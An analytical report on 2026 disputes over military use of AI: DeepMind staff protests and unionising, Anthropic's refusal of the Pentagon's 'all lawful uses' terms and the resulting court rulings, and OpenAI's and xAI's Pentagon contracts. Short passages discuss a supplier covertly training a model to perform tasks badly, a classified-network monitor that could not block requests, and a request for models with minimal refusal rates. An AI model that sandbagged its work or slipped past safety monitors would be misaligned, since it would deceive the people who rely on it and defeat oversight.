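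Google can still refuse a project when it decides case by case. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner cites. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing." The decision may have been right, but because Google didn't officially attribute it to ethics, employees can't hold the company to the same standard next time.

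### DeepMind employees' objections since 2024

In May 2024, before Google changed the principles, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organizations. They also wanted Google to cut off military users and create a new oversight body. The signatories were about 5% of DeepMind's staff, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. TIME, which obtained the letter, described a conflict between DeepMind and Google's cloud business, which was selling DeepMind's AI to governments and armed forces.

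The signatories' main concern was Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. Google said the contract wasn't for military use, according to The Decoder's *Dispute over AI ethics*. One signatory called Google's statement "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser," quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. Biddle (2026) disputes Google's description in The Intercept's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, writing that Nimbus supplies AI tools to Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers.

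The signatories said that military contracts violated Google's own AI rules. That is hard to establish from the 2018 list, which allowed military customers and excluded only certain uses. Their case is stronger under the conditions of DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google, which reportedly ruled out all military use of DeepMind's technology. An oversight body with access to the contracts could have determined whether they violated the 2018 list, but Google didn't create one.

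Management answered in 2026 that Google now judged each project on its merits. At a staff meeting in January, Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, said "the north star" was whether benefits substantially exceed risks, according to Claw Times's summary of a report based on a recording. Hassabis said he was "very comfortable" with this approach and that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments."

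The next month, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military use. Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, asking him to stop any deal that crossed "basic red lines." He also wrote a 25-page proposal with two limits:

- Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack. Missile defense would be exempt.
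- Google's AI would not turn bulk data into profiles of people whom nobody was already investigating.

A seven-person review body would advise on defense contracts. It could delay a deal by no more than ten days, and managers could overrule it, but Google's AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report. This was a practical compromise between a fixed list and managers' private judgment. The Pentagon would probably have rejected the limits, as Turner concedes, but Google could have adopted the review body without the Pentagon's consent.

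By Turner's account, Hassabis sent the proposal to two senior policy staff, who passed it to their subordinates and never gave him an assessment. Other managers kept telling him that Google wouldn't sign a deal without limits. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against such a deal, according to Fortune (2026). Five times as many had signed the Maven letter, when the company was roughly half the size. In April, Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon anyway.

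### The union drive

On May 5, 2026, DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* lists specific demands, including reinstatement of the weapons and surveillance bans, independent ethics oversight and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

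Google declined two weeks later but offered talks through a public mediator, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. On November 12, the unions asked a government committee to order a ballot.

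By December, employees expected to vote soon. The union would represent 1,200 staff according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), or about 1,000 according to Bot Mutiny. Even if employees win, British law would require Google to bargain with a recognized union only over pay, hours and holiday, so the union would need some other way to put pressure on Google over its military customers.

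Its best leverage may be that skilled researchers can leave. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on AI for electrical grids, resigned in October over Google's American and Israeli military contracts. The BBC found several others who had quit or were in dispute with the company over military work, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). In August, some company sources partly blamed low morale for delaying Gemini 3.5 Pro by months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean left that month to start a company, but he has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon.

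### Whether the years of observance count

Google's weapons and surveillance pledge lasted six years and eight months. How much credit the company deserves depends on what it sacrificed for the pledge. In 2018 it gave up further work on Maven and dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Google said at the time that the contract might conflict with its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required certifications, so the pledge may not have been the only reason it withdrew.

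For several years after that, the Pentagon had little use for language models, so keeping the pledge probably didn't cost Google much revenue. It became expensive once models improved and rivals started selling theirs to the military. Google removed the pledge in February 2025, and five months later it won one of the Pentagon's four AI contracts covering "warfighting." The work might have been allowed under the old pledge, but Google no longer had to show that it was.

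Google still deserves credit for its early sacrifices, since many companies would have renewed the Maven contract and waited for the protest to fade. But those sacrifices are poor evidence that Google will keep its current commitments under pressure. Google could have withdrawn the pledge more fairly by announcing the change several months ahead and naming the work it wanted to take on, so that employees who had relied on the pledge could argue against the change or leave.

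Google's new principles didn't cancel a narrower public pledge that DeepMind, Hassabis and Dean signed in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner argues that signatories who stay at Google should explain how their work fits the pledge or say that they no longer stand by it.

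In March 2026, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to depend on Google because it had pulled out of Project Maven and they worried it might do so again, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes.

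## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" demand

By early 2026, OpenAI and Google had dropped pledges that had kept them out of some military work. Anthropic kept two limits in its terms for the Pentagon, even after Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to shut it out of defense work.

### How the talks broke down

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses." From December, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

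| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services |
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that he will designate the company a supply chain risk |
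| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal designation, which Anthropic receives the next day |
| March 6 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in two courts |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the removal order March 5, a day earlier than the appeals court does. The District Court also accepted Anthropic's account of the February 24 meeting, which the government doesn't dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." But he said the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

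He then threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Both threats make sense as ways to pressure a supplier, but they contradict each other, because the first would treat Claude as a danger to the military and the second would treat it as essential.

Trump posted his order more than an hour before the deadline, calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY." Hegseth then ordered that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

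### What Anthropic refused and what it accepted

Anthropic would not permit two uses of Claude:

- Mass surveillance of Americans.
- Lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could pick out a target, decide that the conditions for attacking it are met, and launch the strike without a human.

Anthropic had already agreed to many other uses, including offensive hacking and some intelligence collection. During the talks it offered to give up all but two of its remaining restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which summarizes a court filing by the company. The offer would have let the Pentagon use Claude to plan raids or search the communications of an entire foreign population, as long as American law allowed it.

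Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was too unreliable to kill people without supervision. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon said publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, it and Anthropic disagreed less about what the military should do than about whether a supplier could set written limits on it.

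### The government's case

American voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do, but they did not elect Amodei. If a supplier can attach its own rules to a technology that the military depends on, it is making military policy, and citizens can't vote that policy out. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals court, argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public.

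Someone can accept this argument without trusting the Trump administration, because a company with the opposite politics could use the same power to stop a future president from defending an ally. Amodei lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse powerful AI, so he has reason to worry about a company that sets the rules for an army.

A supplier's limits can also cause problems during an operation, because people disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" or a weapon becomes "autonomous," and an officer may not have time to ask the supplier. Michael told the District Court that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A drone flying at 120 miles an hour covers four miles in two minutes, so a base under attack can't wait for a supplier to return a call.

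The technical argument concerns new versions of Claude, which the Pentagon needs to stay up to date. Nobody can fully inspect a model, so a company that disapproved of a war could train the next version to do certain tasks badly. The government doesn't have to show that Anthropic plans to do this. As AFPI argued, a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. In its brief, quoted by Law&Crime, the government said judges should defer most to the secretary on such "predictive national-security assessments."

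All this makes a strong case for replacing Anthropic but a weaker one for the designation, because the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The government's answer is that canceling Anthropic's own contract would not have stopped Claude from reaching the military inside other contractors' products, as it did through Palantir.

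### Anthropic's case and its supporters

Anthropic's basic answer is that declining to sell something is not a veto. The Pentagon remained free to build autonomous weapons with another company's model. In a January email, Amodei told Michael that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Similarly, an aircraft maker can refuse to certify a plane for flying in ice without taking control of the air force.

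The comparison works better for weapons than for surveillance. Claude is probably already good enough to sort through Americans' records, and Amodei's main worry was that officials would be able to do it legally. That worry rests on a judgment about what the law should be, which voters and legislators would normally make. Anthropic's best defense is that any person or company may decline to take part in something lawful that it thinks is wrong.

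The answer is also less convincing while a customer depends on the product. The military was using Claude in operations, and the six-month transition period shows that it couldn't replace Claude immediately. Until it did, Anthropic's limits applied to it in practice. But those limits had been in the terms since the Pentagon began using Claude, so Anthropic did not introduce them after the military had become dependent.

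Anthropic responds to the concern about retraining by pointing out that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to install it. This is a good answer to crude sabotage but less reassuring about subtle changes, since testers can try only a small share of the situations in which a model will be used. But the Pentagon would have the same problem with any AI supplier, and the government conceded in the District Court that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

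Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the appeals court, according to its filing. The signers included 149 former judges, retired military leaders, former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Two groups had reasons of their own that went beyond contract law:

- Civil liberties organizations were concerned about both free speech and surveillance. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked to be heard in ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They saw the designation as punishment for speaking about a real danger, because the government can already buy large amounts of Americans' personal data and AI makes that data far more revealing.
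- Catholic moral theologians and ethicists defended the limits themselves. In Catholic teaching, a human being who can answer morally for a killing must make the decision to kill, and mass surveillance offends human dignity. The Faith Family Technology Network, another religious group, also filed a brief.

The theologians' argument is broader than Anthropic's. They object to autonomous weapons because a machine has no conscience, which would be true even if it never hit the wrong target. Amodei's objection would no longer apply if Claude improved enough.

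### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company could win in one court and lose in another. Congress wrote both laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

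| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Systems covered | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
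| Warning to the supplier | The law doesn't require it | Required in advance, unless national security is urgent |
| Less drastic measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | Same |
| Court that ruled | District Court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive review |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27 | Anthropic lost on September 25 |

Neither law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. His lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized this part of his February 27 order.

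### Judge Lin's rulings

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the San Francisco case continued. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and that the case was about whether the government had broken the law by going further. The *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* explains that Trump's order would have prevented even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Hegseth's order would have barred a company from military work for using Claude in a customer service chatbot. Lin found that these measures looked "designed to punish Anthropic."

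In August, she made most of her findings final. She held that Congress wrote the statute out of concern about covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, and that a company that argues openly over a contract is not an "adversary." The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The record contained no discussion of less drastic measures.

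Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Her evidence came largely from the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe this, because the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

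The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it had no access to installed models, he discussed only the risk from new versions. On the morning of March 4, the day after the designation, he had emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The email makes it hard to believe that he considered Anthropic a likely saboteur.

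Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers, because the company had barely argued the point. She also ruled for several agencies that had done nothing to carry out the order or had taken only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit and the word "manipulate"

In April, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it reviewed the case. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. On September 25, the panel upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

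The case depended largely on "manipulate," the last verb in the 2018 law. The majority read the word broadly and did not require a bad motive. Under that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, which may deny the Pentagon some of Claude's functions. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

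The wording partly supports this reading. In 2018, Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary," and "manipulate" instead of "subvert." It also added "extract data," which a company can do without malice. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older, narrower law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate" limit its meaning. The list begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," so she read "manipulate," the last item, as also limited to deceptive and subversive acts. Similarly, nobody would think a football league that bans "punching, kicking or otherwise handling" opponents has banned handshakes. Henderson concluded that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

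Her reading is more plausible because the majority's could let a secretary find a supply chain risk in almost any AI supplier. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, such as for help with biological weapons. If that counts as manipulation, the law would do little to separate dangerous suppliers from inconvenient ones. The secretary must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining each use of Claude. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

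At the oral argument in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description is accurate, but it applies equally to the models the Pentagon was buying from Anthropic's competitors.

The majority made a stronger argument about the danger of a model refusing an order in combat. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. In the majority's view, elected leaders and their appointees should decide which risks to accept. "In our Republic, it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance them, Katsas wrote (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

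The two courts also disagreed about free speech, and the difference between the statutes doesn't explain that. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had found that the cause was Anthropic's public criticism of what the Pentagon wanted. The majority's distinction doesn't fully answer her finding, because the government can punish a company for airing a dispute without objecting to its views on regulation.

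The Pentagon had also given Anthropic no warning, saying the matter was urgent. The majority considered any error harmless because Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons on March 19, replied, and lost its request for reconsideration in June. That later review was a weak remedy, since Anthropic's customers had already been reading about the designation for three months.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that an American company had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations. The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for other contractors.

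The petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them. Under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it in their other business.

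### The leaked memo and the apology

On February 27, hours after the Pentagon cut ties, Amodei sent his staff an angry message, which The Information published on March 4. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "just straight up lies." He said the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had held its red lines "with integrity."

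Amodei apologized the day after the leak. He said that he regretted the message's tone, that he had written it on a difficult day, and that it didn't reflect his considered views. He did not withdraw the two limits.

The government later cited the memo in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic. It can't have been a reason for the designation, which Hegseth signed the day before the memo became public. But it may have hurt the chances of a settlement. The memo leaked on the same day that Michael sent his email about being "very close," and the emails in the court record end there.

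The memo is also evidence about Amodei's motives, as his Gulf memo was. In July 2025, he gave staff reasons for taking Gulf money that he had not given the public. This time his private explanation for refusing matched his public one, except that it also expressed resentment toward OpenAI. That resentment is a reason to treat his claims about OpenAI cautiously, but it doesn't suggest that he had a hidden reason for keeping the limits.

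### What the refusal cost and what it gained

The contract itself was small, at no more than $200 million over two years. Anthropic had said in February that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so even the full amount was minor:

$100 million a year ÷ $14 billion a year = 0.7%

The threatened loss was far larger. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars." A $3 billion loss, for example, would be about a fifth of a year's revenue at the February rate.

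Most of that loss probably never happened, because Lin blocked the broadest measures after 27 days. The documented damage is smaller. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic also lost its classified military work over the following months. According to Defense News, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in business, but it has not published figures that would let outsiders check.

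There were gains too. Right after the ban, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. A subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, so we can work out how many new subscribers would have replaced the lost revenue:

| Revenue lost per year | New subscribers needed |
|---|---|
| $100 million (the contract at its maximum) | About 420,000 |
| $3 billion (the example above) | 12.5 million |

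The publicity could plausibly have made up for losing the contract, but hardly for the full set of threatened measures. By the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled from the February rate, and its valuation had risen steeply. The government cited this growth to argue that the designation had done no harm. Lin answered that her injunction had been protecting the company by then. The growth is also weak evidence that the refusal attracted customers, because Anthropic was already growing quickly before the dispute and released better models after it.

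We should judge the refusal as evidence of Anthropic's values by what Amodei could expect on February 26. Two days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency. Even a one-in-five chance of losing $3 billion is an expected loss of $600 million, three times the contract's maximum value. Amodei couldn't have known that a judge would step in within a month or that Anthropic's app would top the charts.

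Giving in would also have hurt Anthropic. It recruits researchers who care about safety, and some might have left if it had dropped its last two limits under a public threat. The refusal is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of principle than the size of the threat suggests, but it is still much stronger evidence than any policy document, because Anthropic kept a specific limit after a powerful customer had said what the penalty would be.

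### How the limits compare with the earlier warnings

Both limits fit what Amodei had written about concentrated power. *The Adolescence of Technology* names four tools that could help a government dominate its people, though the contract limits are much narrower than that list. He published the essay in January 2026, in the middle of the negotiations, so it is not fully independent evidence of what he believed beforehand. But Anthropic's military terms had contained both limits long before then.

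| Tool in the essay | Limit Anthropic insisted on |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | No use of Claude to attack without a human, because the models are not yet reliable |
| Mass surveillance | None of Americans, but no such limit for foreigners |
| Personalized propaganda | None |
| Strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck" | None |

It is hard to explain why Anthropic did not insist on a limit on propaganda. Amodei's essay condemned mass propaganda as firmly as mass surveillance, and Anthropic's 2024 exceptions for intelligence agencies had still banned disinformation. Yet Anthropic says it offered in the talks to drop all but two of its restrictions. Claude's training might still make it refuse some of this work, and American law restricts some domestic propaganda, but Amodei wanted a surveillance limit because he thought existing law was not enough.

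The limit on weapons has a different problem because it is based on reliability. In the essay, Amodei's greatest fear about autonomous weapons was that a few people could command a drone army that never disobeys. That danger grows as the weapons get better. If a future Claude could tell soldiers from civilians as well as a trained officer can, Anthropic's stated reason for refusing would no longer apply, just as the danger in the essay became serious. A limit based on the essay would instead set the number of people who must be able to stop an attack, however accurate the weapon is.

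Anthropic had a practical reason to ask for few, narrow limits. The more limits a supplier insists on, the easier it is to accuse it of running the military, and Hegseth made that accusation when Anthropic insisted on only two. A supplier also has the most authority on the reliability of its own product, so an argument about reliability was easier to defend than a theory about coups. But a narrow limit protects less, and a limit on Claude alone can't stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same purpose.

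## The contracts other companies signed with the Pentagon in 2026

Late on February 27, hours after Hegseth cut Anthropic off, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), he said the deal reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force." These sound like the limits that had just led Hegseth to drop Anthropic. Tech Policy Press, an online journal, found it perplexing that the same demands could end one agreement and be used to promote the next. Much of the explanation is in how OpenAI and the Pentagon worded them.

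### What OpenAI agreed to in February

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also published part of the contract, which first permits the Pentagon to use its system "for all lawful purposes" and then sets limits. Anthropic had refused to permit use for all lawful purposes.

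The limits mostly restrict unlawful use. Such limits forbid nothing that the law doesn't already forbid, but they make breaking the law a breach of contract too, and OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a violation.

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using the company's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

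The Pentagon can also rewrite its directive. OpenAI says this wouldn't matter because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today," but *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that under long-standing legal doctrine, "lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful when the customer acts. The published contract text gives OpenAI only a little support. It cites the directive by date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

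### The March amendment

The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities," meaning a list of existing laws and orders. Critics immediately asked about information that companies sell. Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract, Axios reported. On March 2, OpenAI published two additions:

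- The Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.
- The Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information."

OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

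### A worked example: buying data on Americans

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a month of location records for a million American phones and asks an AI model to work out where each owner lives, works, worships and attends political meetings.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to get someone's location data from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had bought such data from brokers, decided that the ruling didn't cover purchases, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. In a CBS interview, Dario Amodei said of a similar example, "That actually isn't illegal. It was just never useful before," The Decoder reported.

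Some assumed numbers show why it was never useful. If an analyst needs ten minutes per phone, the job takes 83 people a full year:

1,000,000 × 10 minutes = about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of 2,000 working hours

If a model can do each profile for a cent, the whole job costs $10,000.

The next table shows how four rules apply to this job and to a second job, in which the office searches the same records for people who met a foreign spy.

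| Rule | Profiling the million Americans | Searching their records for a spy's contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Allowed, on the Pentagon's reading of the law | Allowed |
| OpenAI's February clause | Unclear, because bought data may not be "private" and an office with a stated purpose may not be "unconstrained" | Probably allowed |
| OpenAI's March amendment | Banned | Probably allowed, because the office isn't deliberately monitoring most of these people |
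| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Banned | Depends on what counts as mass surveillance |

The amendment therefore improved the contract a good deal. The amendment opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws," which a government lawyer might use to argue that the ban covers only what the law already forbids. But that reading would make the mention of bought data pointless, since the government believes it can legally buy such data.

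Intelligence agencies have long considered it legal to gather Americans' information while pursuing someone else, which they call incidental collection. In 2013, a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and he answered, "Not wittingly," according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Edward Snowden's leaks soon showed that the NSA did collect such data. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentional" could serve as the same kind of excuse as "wittingly."

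OpenAI also seems to have misjudged the law that the first version of its contract relied on. Someone on X asked Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security work, whether the Pentagon could analyze commercially available data on a large scale. She replied that it had "no legal authority to do this." But The Intercept cited a declassified 2022 government report describing the practice.

### The safeguards outside the text

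OpenAI argues that its red lines are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because they don't depend on contract language alone. It runs its models only in the cloud, keeps control of its own safety systems, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military.

Restricting the models to the cloud keeps them off edge devices, such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on such a device. But a model in a data center can still choose targets and send them to a weapon. The restriction also barely limits the Pentagon for now, because today's language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone, as a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. By September, the military was using ChatGPT in Maven, the system that helps commanders choose targets. Michael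 told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions "a lot better than Anthropic," according to Vincent.

The safety systems matter more. Anthropic could not see what users typed into Claude on classified networks, and its monitor there could not block anything. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its filters and can run and update them during the deployment. If so, it can stop a forbidden request as it happens. But according to CNBC, Altman told staff on March 3 that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the contract.

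The cleared staff both support the military's use of the system and oversee it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a contract document dated February 27, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Under the contract, OpenAI engineers help the military install and use the system and may work in "warfighting support settings," including combatant commands. An engineer assigned to make the system useful to a command has a conflict of interest in reporting that command for misusing it. OpenAI says safety researchers will also be involved. The government redacted the document's entire "System Oversight" section.

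Another document from the lawsuit calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates," according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it isn't supplying models with their "guardrails off." OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon now says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

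These denials are specific, and a later release could prove them false, so they deserve some weight. But the February 27 contract has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, and the government blacked out that text too.

### How staff, users and critics reacted

On March 2, Altman told employees that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal on a Friday. He wrote that the company had been trying to calm the conflict, but that "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy." He later shared the message publicly.

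Some OpenAI employees were openly uneasy. Noam Brown, a researcher, said the first version had "left legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance using AI. According to TechRadar, he thought the new wording addressed them but said the world shouldn't have to trust AI labs or intelligence agencies for its safety. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said everyday people and civilians in conflict zones would lose the most. Nolan reported that at least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT.

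In March, The Intercept argued that the public had to trust OpenAI's account of the contract's limits, because neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon would release the contract. Mulligan had first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that only releasing the contract could clear things up. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, doubted that the contract excluded the NSA, since the military would want OpenAI's help with intelligence on Iran. Carson isn't a neutral critic, because Anthropic partly funds the political group he co-founded.

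The criticism is sound even if OpenAI described its terms honestly. One clause can cancel another, so a few published paragraphs can't establish what a contract permits. Lawfare, a legal publication, added that OpenAI hadn't identified the type of contract. Papers that The Intercept later obtained showed that the deal expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, but the parts that would settle most of the argument are redacted.

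### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

xAI had signed first. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the agreement on February 23, four days before Anthropic's deadline. Until then, Claude had been the only model on the military's most sensitive systems. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*, and no one has reported any limits that it asked for.

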